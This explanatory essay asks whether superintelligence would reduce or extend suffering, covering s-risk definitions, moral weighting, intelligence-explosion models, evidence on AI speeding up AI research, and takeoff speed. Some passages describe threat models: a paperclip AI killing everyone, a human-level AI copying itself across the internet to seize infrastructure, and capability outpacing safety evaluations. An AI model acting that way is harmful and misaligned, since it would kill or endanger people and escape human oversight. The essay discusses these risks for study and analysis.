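# Whether Superintelligence Would Reduce or Extend Suffering

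## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive task. Such a system could end much of today's suffering, or create more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on facts about minds and machines. Judging either outcome also requires deciding how much suffering matters relative to everything else.

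Writers on the question give three answers. David Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) argues that greater intelligence reduces suffering, because a mind that fully grasped what others feel could not wantonly hurt them. Writers on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) warn that greater power could extend suffering far beyond anything in history. However, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), by Brian Tomasik, one of the first of these writers, leaves open whether human-controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which makes the result depend on the agent's goals.

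Someone can accept Bostrom's thesis and still fear s-risks. Many s-risk scenarios begin with a highly capable AI whose goals don't take suffering into account.

### Goals, control and digital minds

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI can be intelligent in this sense without being morally good. Much of the discussion therefore concerns value alignment, the match between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its makers, or people generally, meant it to have.

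Anthony DiGiovanni concludes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that solving alignment looks neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. People already tolerate a great deal of suffering when it serves their ends. DiGiovanni cites a figure of about 70 billion land animals killed for meat in 2020, and an AI that faithfully served the same demand could expand the practice. An AI could also miss its makers' goals completely and cause no suffering, if it had no use for anything that can feel.

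How much one agent's goals would shape the future depends on how much power it held. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says its powers include preventing any threat to its supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. An Earth government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

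A singleton could stop an arms race that no state could safely leave on its own. It would also remove the ordinary remedies for bad government, since no other state would remain to intervene, take in refugees or set a better example. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might last forever. Depending on how well it governed, it could therefore protect its inhabitants from suffering or keep them suffering indefinitely.

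A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether a copied brain or an AI that has experiences. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take seriously the possibility that some digital minds would be sentient. DiGiovanni notes that their capacity to suffer is philosophically controversial, and Pearce rejects it for the computers we have. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the longer paper from which his essay on benevolence comes, Pearce calls digital computers zombies, meaning that they process information and feel nothing. If that is also true of every future computer, no program will ever suffer, and much of the worry about astronomical suffering would be unfounded, for reasons that will be clear from the numbers below.

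### Suffering, s-risks and three kinds of bad outcome

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Magnus Vinding defines suffering as an overall bad feeling in a given moment, and happiness as an overall good one. By this definition, a runner with aching legs who is enjoying the race feels pain but does not suffer, because the pain is part of an experience that is good overall.

There are two definitions of an s-risk. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Gloor, 2016), an earlier essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, instead compares the suffering with the amount we should expect in the future and could do something about. Suppose the future will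 contain 10^30 miserable lives that people could prevent, and an event adds another 10^16. That addition is enormous compared with the suffering in Earth's history but trivial compared with the rest of that future, so only the first definition counts the event as an s-risk. The first definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require a forecast of everything else that might go wrong.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some time experiences hellish suffering, and the population is so large that this fraction alone suffers many times more than has been suffered in Earth's whole history. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some time have predominantly unhappy lives than predominantly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones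 among everyone who will ever live.

In their arithmetic, each happy life counts as +1, each unhappy life as −1, and a life that never begins as 0. The example uses three imaginary worlds, each lasting three generations, with people counted in units of 10^16. The unhappy lives are assumed to be hellish.

| World | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Happy minus unhappy | Type of outcome |
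|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 happy, 1 unhappy | 99 happy, 1 unhappy | 99 happy, 1 unhappy | +294 | Astronomical |
| B | 40 happy, 60 unhappy | 90 happy, 10 unhappy | 90 happy, 10 unhappy | +140 | Astronomical and net |
| C | 40 happy, 60 unhappy | 40 happy, 60 unhappy | 40 happy, 60 unhappy | −60 | All three |

World B recovers from a terrible period, but World C never does. Most inhabitants of World A would think it a splendid place, but at any moment 10^16 people there are in hell.

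The categories are crude. A planet with six billion miserable people and four billion happy ones fits the wording of a net suffering outcome, although its suffering would fall far short of many times the total in Earth's history. The +1 and −1 also ignore intensity, so a lifetime of torture counts the same as a lifetime that is somewhat worse than neutral. Sotala called the scheme "very simplified" in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018).

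### Why scale dominates the discussion

The large numbers come from estimates of how many minds the universe could hold. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and another paper's estimate that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. Even if only one in a billion of the minds around one star lived in misery, there would be 10^16 miserable minds. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion humans have ever been born, so that would be roughly 85,000 times as many miserable minds as humans who have ever lived.

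The human total is a guess. PRB says its method may undercount early populations, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* argues that 117 billion is far too small. Doubling the total would still leave a ratio of more than 40,000.

Including animals makes a bigger difference to the comparison, but future suffering could still vastly exceed everything in Earth's past. At the 2020 rate, farms would need around 140,000 years to kill 10^16 land animals, but wild animals have been living and dying for hundreds of millions of years. If their suffering counts in full, the suffering of 10^16 miserable minds may not vastly exceed the past total. However, 10^16 was a billionth of the minds around one star, and the colonisation estimate covers whole galaxies.

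The figure of 10^25 minds per star makes sense only for minds that run on computers, since the Sun supports about eight billion people today. Vinding also quotes Bostrom's estimates that the accessible universe could sustain at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or about 10^60 years if minds can run on other hardware. Whether computers can feel therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 10^26. If Pearce is right that they can't, an s-risk among biological beings would still be possible, since 10^34 years is enough for 10^32 lives of a century each.

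All these figures are estimates of how many minds physics might allow. Nobody knows whether anyone will settle other stars or fill them with minds. But in populations this large, even a tiny fraction can be an enormous number. Suppose a superintelligence ended all human misery on Earth, and its descendants then filled one distant star system with 10^25 minds, of which a billionth suffered. Those suffering minds would outnumber the people the AI had rescued by more than a million to one, even if all eight billion people alive today had been miserable.

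The number of miserable people can grow even as their share of the population falls. If a tenth of today's eight billion people lead miserable lives, that is 800 million people. In a population of 10^16, a misery rate of one in a thousand would be a hundred times lower but would still mean 10^13 miserable people, more than twelve thousand times as many as today. Someone who asks whether suffering would fall has to say whether they mean the share or the total.

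In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor use an even more lopsided case to separate s-risks from existential risks. They imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy beings are one in ten billion, which would be less than one person on today's Earth. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In this case intelligent life has survived and realised nearly all its potential, so the event is not an existential risk. It is still an s-risk, because 10^25 unhappy beings are an astronomical number in absolute terms.

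Whether s-risks count as existential risks depends on what humanity's "potential" means. In the podcast interview, Sotala remarks that one could picture this potential as a civilisation in which nobody ever needs to suffer. Every s-risk would then also be an existential risk, since any large amount of suffering would fall short of that ideal.

### How the moral yardstick changes the verdict

People can agree on every fact about that future, with its 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, and still disagree about whether it would be better than an empty universe.

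A classical utilitarian holds that the best outcome has the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel, so the total is 10^35 minus 10^25. The suffering reduces the total by one part in ten billion, so on this view the future is overwhelmingly good. Classical utilitarians would still prefer to have the happy beings without the unhappy ones. Sotala and Gloor explain that classical utilitarians could accept an astronomical or even a net suffering outcome for the sake of greater happiness elsewhere or later, but never a pan-generational net suffering outcome, where the final sum is negative.

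Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness. The simplest version multiplies suffering by some weight before subtracting it from happiness. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. The imagined future still comes out positive with a weight of 1,000 or even a million, and turns negative only once the weight passes ten billion. Vinding finds this alarming because a person can demand what sounds like a very generous ratio of happiness to suffering and still approve of more torment than the Earth could physically contain.

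Other suffering-focused views reject the exchange altogether. Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering, so the 10^35 happy lives could not compensate for the 10^25 unhappy ones if those were that bad. Others hold that we have strong reason not to create miserable lives but no comparable reason to create happy ones. They count the happy beings as zero and the unhappy ones as a loss, so they judge the empty universe better. A third group, drawing on Epicurean and Buddhist thought, regards happiness as the absence of suffering, so that creating a happy being is no better than not creating one.

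The position on happy lives matches a common intuition that we have a moral reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. The position is hard to turn into a consistent theory, as Sotala and Gloor acknowledge. They cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who finds it remarkably hard to formulate any acceptable ranking of outcomes in which adding a person is neutral. Versions that avoid this problem can treat a new life as neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire at all.

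Prioritarians care about benefits to everyone but give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. In the imagined future, they would put resources into relieving the 10^25 before making the 10^35 even happier or adding more of them. Whether they would prefer an empty universe depends on how steeply the weights rise, which prioritarianism alone does not specify.

Rights-based theorists start from what may be done to an individual. If a mind suffers enormously and has no meaningful way to escape, they can object that this violates its right to autonomy, and on the usual understanding of rights, the happiness of strangers does not justify the violation. Some, following the philosopher Tom Regan, extend rights to animals. They would condemn whoever knowingly created the 10^25, without deciding whether the future as a whole is better than nothing.

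### Less suffering and a better world

Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, one of Bostrom's examples, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips using machines that feel nothing. Suffering would end permanently because no minds would be left to suffer. No outcome could be better if we judged only by the amount of suffering, yet most writers on AI risk treat this kind of future as the central disaster to avoid. A classical utilitarian would call it a catastrophe because of all the happiness that would never exist.

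People with suffering-focused views disagree about this case. Someone who wanted only to minimise total suffering would have to rank the silent galaxy first. Many others would not, because a person can see no duty to create happy people and still think it wrong to kill those who exist and want to live. Vinding argues for reducing suffering through cooperation and a firm commitment to non-violence, and he says happiness may be worth pursuing for its own sake even if it cannot justify torment.

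If a flourishing population doubles and its few misfortunes double with it, suffering has increased, but a classical utilitarian will say that the world has improved. A forecast that superintelligence would reduce or increase suffering therefore does not by itself show whether anyone should want it. Some measures would make extinction less likely but astronomical suffering more likely, or the other way round, and people with different values will disagree about them. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking first for measures that lower one of these risks without raising the other, because people on both sides could support them.

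## How AI that improves AI could produce an intelligence explosion

The most discussed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each turn of the loop came faster than the last, it would cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capability. An explosion would leave people little time to correct a mistake in an AI's goals, so a forecast of future suffering depends partly on how likely an explosion is.

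### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

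A machine that beats people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, so it is fairly safe to infer that it could design better ones. But defining such a machine doesn't show that anyone can build it. I. J. Good believed that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

The step from better machines to an explosion is weaker. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument relies on repetition, with one AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. Each AI could be better than the last even as progress slowed down. Suppose every new system is 10% better at research than its predecessor, but the next 10% takes twice as much work. Each generation would then take about 80% longer than the one before, and the tenth would take roughly 200 times as long as the first.

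In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In their models, an explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if research comes to depend on something AI cannot supply.

The loop could also start before Good's machine exists, because an AI that was good only at AI research could still speed that research up. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think companies may well automate AI research before most other kinds of work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

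Chan and colleagues focus on software. A company can use an improved AI for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

### Bostrom's formula and three growth curves

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of the process as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the AI takes over more of the work, optimization power starts to rise with the AI's own intelligence.

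Let I be the system's intelligence and dI/dt the rate at which it rises. If a fixed team of people works on a problem of fixed difficulty, the rate is constant, dI/dt = c, and intelligence rises in a straight line. If the AI does the work itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, then dI/dt = kI, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.

The speed of improvement may also rise more than proportionally with intelligence, for instance because a more intelligent system is easier to improve. Then dI/dt = kI^a, with a above 1. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve is a hyperbola that approaches infinity at a finite date.

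The table compares the three curves when intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.1 a year. For the hyperbola, a is 2.

| Equation | Curve | Years to double | Years to reach 4 times | Years to reach 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dI/dt = c | Straight line | 10 | 30 | 9,990 |
| dI/dt = kI | Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 69 |
| dI/dt = kI^2 | Hyperbola | 5 | 7.5 | 9.99 |

Someone watching only the early part of the process would have trouble telling which equation applied. After one year the straight line is at 1.10 and the hyperbola at 1.11, but the hyperbola becomes infinite after ten years.

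No real machine can become infinitely intelligent. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he treats the vertical line as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before that date. A hyperbola could still describe the rise well for a while. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, capability could grow enormously even in a short period.

He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date. If dA/dt = A log A, where A is the AI's capability, then capability grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential.

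A further obstacle is generation time, Ord's term for how long it takes to go once round the loop. If every generation takes at least some fixed time, capability can't become infinite by any finite date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can currently take three months or more. If every generation needed a run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year. Companies can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how far that can go.

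### When research effort outpaces harder ideas

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for I to double. Economists often avoid the problem by measuring software efficiency instead. They adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^m

Here A is the efficiency of the software, so doubling A halves the computing needed for a given task. R is the amount of research labour.

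The exponent m describes how much progress speeds up when researchers are added. If m is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 50%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

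Steady progress in ordinary technologies such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers. A fixed human staff working on AI would likewise make slower progress over time.

Full automation makes R proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for R makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+m−b), which has the same form as kI^a. The growth rate rises with A only if m is greater than b. Economists usually write this condition as r = m/b > 1. When r is above 1, the research workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

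Suppose that m is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes one year. Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024, and the time they take depends on b:

| b | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 7% longer | 22 months | 13.9 years |

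Progress can still be gradual after r crosses the threshold of 1. With r at 1.2, the tenth doubling of software efficiency still takes over half a year. With r below 1, progress slows, but the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient within 14 years.

Chan and colleagues work through a much faster case, using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages were 1.40 for m and 1.01 for b. With these averages, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, which matches recent progress in training efficiency, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now after about 17 months.

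This calculation assumes full automation and ignores limits on computing power and data. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow. They measured research labour by counting published authors in each subfield, which is a crude proxy for effort.

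An m of 1.40 is also strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6, whereas m is normally at most 1 in Jones's model because researchers get in each other's way. If m were 1 and b stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would vanish. The dramatic forecast therefore depends heavily on a doubtful parameter. This doesn't show that the true r is below 1, because a new fit with m held at 1 would probably change b as well.

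Chan and colleagues describe another source of error. The historical data come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from that added power, which would make the estimates of r too high. However, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and including those could raise r.

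Measuring efficiency does not fully capture research ability, because a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have. Ord observes that the standard model describes an explosion of AI labour more than an explosion of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

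*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability. In its model, greater efficiency produces more AI research from each unit of computing, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another. Extra copies of an AI are therefore less useful while some essential work still depends on people. The model leaves out the possibility that shortages of computing power could stop the explosion.

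### Many small improvements, or a sudden jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of superintelligence, thought an AI project could rise very suddenly in capability, which he called "foom". He argued that earlier technologies had left inventors' brains unchanged, whereas an AI would improve the system that makes the improvements. The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, disagreed with him in a long public debate.

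Hanson thinks intelligence depends on getting a great many details right. He had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures, or overall system designs, make a huge difference. To get far ahead in learning, a project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which he considered very hard for a small team.

Tomasik finds this broadly persuasive. He writes that almost all past innovations in AI came in tiny steps, and that even human evolution was gradual, since no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. He also cites J. Storrs Hall's argument that to become a world superpower, an AI would have to outpace the entire world economy, and that it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do.

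Hanson's evidence puts a limit on how much one idea can achieve, but it has little bearing on how many ideas an automated workforce could test in a month, and a thousand small improvements could add up to a large one. Hall's comparison also sets too high a standard for the start of an explosion, when AI would only have to outpace human AI researchers. Hanson's doubts about small teams apply less well to today's leading AI companies, which employ thousands of researchers. Those doubts are more convincing as a reason to think that no single project will leave all its competitors far behind.

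Tomasik gives another reason to expect a slower rise. He argues that it is easier to improve something less intelligent than oneself than something equally intelligent. So far, people have improved systems that were less capable than humans in most respects. An AI would find it harder to improve a system as intelligent as itself, so past progress may be a poor guide.

Tomasik's point amounts to a high value of b in the growth equation, meaning that improvements become harder as the software gets better. But AI agents can make a change, measure the result and keep whatever works, and this trial and error could continue even on systems that no agent fully understands. How much it would help depends on whether good tests exist, and a program's speed is easier to test than the soundness of its judgement.

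Tomasik concedes that the strongest case for a rapid rise in AI ability rests on speed and copying. An AI with only the ability of a human researcher could still think much faster than a person, and a company could run as many copies of it as it had chips for.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies that might be. They calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, which they treat as a day's work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. To allow for error in the second figure, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

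The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, and that the company would use all this computing power for research. The millions of copies would also probably duplicate each other's work. However, even the lowest figure is hundreds of times larger than the staff of any AI company, so the workforce would still be enormous even if a good deal of it were wasted.

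An AI could also become dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Tomasik finds it more plausible that a human-level AI would spread copies of itself over the internet and take control of important infrastructure than that one system would rapidly make itself superintelligent.

### Bottlenecks in the research process

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Scientists have long used their discoveries to build better research tools, but this loop has not produced an explosion.

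Work that people must still do can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work in a research project and people must do the other 10%. Even if AI finished its share instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, the company that makes it, reviewing that code became the bottleneck.

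The same thing can happen inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole system. Some programs also have little room to improve. One already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI starts to help with the part holding it up.

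Chollet's objection is strongest if the same bottlenecks remain. AI companies have a strong incentive to automate the slowest step next, and each step they automate raises the maximum speed-up. If the human share of the project falls from 10% to 1%, that maximum rises from 10 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and colleagues finding that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

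Training data could become scarce too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well because a program can quickly measure whether a change helped, but it is less suited to biology, where experiments are slow and expensive.

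AI could therefore become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with research on algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI might then make breakthroughs in mathematics but progress slowly on messier problems. The resulting system would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence, but it might discover methods that let AI learn other things quickly.

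### Limits of computing power

AI research requires computers as well as ideas, because researchers have to run experiments. If a company replaced all its researchers with millions of AIs but bought no new chips, the AIs might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson replied in a 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that this problem need not prevent an intelligence explosion. More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, and skilled researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. Their argument is strongest if researchers can use small experiments to predict results in large systems. If they have to test each idea at close to full size, experiments become more expensive as the best models grow.

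In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, which measures how readily a company can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion is possible whenever m is greater than b, as before. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits what any number of AI researchers can do. An explosion would then require a negative b, meaning that ideas became easier to find as the software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion on its own.

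Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from how the companies changed their mix of computing and staff in response. An elasticity that high would allow an intelligence explosion.

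They then counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, instead of the total amount of research computing. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments. The two results differ sharply because a unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages, while a full-size experiment became more expensive as the models grew.

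The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training its models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same factor every year, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. But if the true ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong.

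Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only about 1.5 a year at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a company trains with a great deal of computing power. An AI that invented many such designs might have to wait for new data centres to exploit them. However, people may have found large-scale methods because they expected more chips and looked for methods that would use them. An AI doing research with a fixed supply of chips would look for different methods.

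The supply of chips can also grow, because more capable AI earns its makers more money, which they can spend on computing to produce still more capable AI. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate progress on its own, the two loops together could do so. The economic loop would be slower, since companies have to build data centres and get permission for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

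### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses evidence from inside the company because public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to its figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

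Counting code is a poor way to measure research, because a program can be long and useless and writing code is only part of the job. Anthropic also compared how well people and Claude chose the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is better evidence about judgement, but it covers single decisions, not whole projects.

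In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a model could easily overrate work that resembles its own.

Even if the ratings are accurate, Claude leading a quarter of the work has a limited effect on research speed. If the 26% is a share of working time, Claude finishes its part instantly, and the rest takes as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger if Claude also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller if they spend time checking its work.

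Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is consistent with a rapidly rising index, because AI can take over much of the work before the whole process runs twice as fast, especially if it takes over the easy parts first.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare the loop's strength with the strength needed for progress to accelerate. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Using past data on algorithms, researchers and computing, they calculated that progress would accelerate even without growth in human labour or computing if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

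To estimate the actual effect, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period. For the end, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

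Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, and a 2025 experiment found that AI had made experienced programmers less productive. In a 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Correcting the figure would put the loop further below the threshold.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures the computing used for AI labour, not the value of the resulting work, but a company would be unlikely to expand the work so quickly if it produced nothing useful. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

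The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues mention a similar weakness, which is that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. A system with such gaps could still do a great deal of AI research, but people would have to step in whenever it got stuck.

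Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers' agreement on this point is not independent confirmation.

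They also extrapolate from the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Since 2024 this length has doubled about every three months. If the trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people several months. The trend is based on test tasks, and AI that succeeds on such tests does not always make people more productive at real work.

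Forecasters disagree about how soon AI that improves AI will speed up progress. In a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines gains in computing and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good prediction record, gave an 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are closer than they look, because such an AI could exist without tripling the pace of progress if it had to wait for chips and experiments.

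## How the speed of the transition affects value alignment

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it lasted an afternoon, people would be stuck with whatever goals the AI had when takeoff began. Over twenty years, they could find and correct many mistakes, but other companies and governments would also have time to catch up, and some of them might be less careful.

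### Measuring takeoff speed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments could respond to a slow takeoff while it was happening. In a fast one, nobody would have time to deliberate, so the outcome would depend on preparations people had already made.

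In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would transform the economy faster than anything in history.

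The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. If AI went from human-level to superintelligent in three years, after weaker AI had already caused a long economic boom, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. But a company might instead spend the three years using its best systems only for its own research. World output would then grow normally until the company released them, and might double within a year afterward. That takeoff would still be moderate by Bostrom's definition, but fast by Christiano's.

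Speed is also different from continuity. Progress can be fast without sudden jumps, as in the growth equations where each doubling takes less time than the last, or slow, with a few breakthroughs separated by years of stagnation. However, smooth progress can look like a jump to the people checking it. If an AI's capability doubles every week and a thorough safety evaluation takes four weeks, then by the time the evaluators finish, the company will have a system sixteen times as capable as the one they tested.

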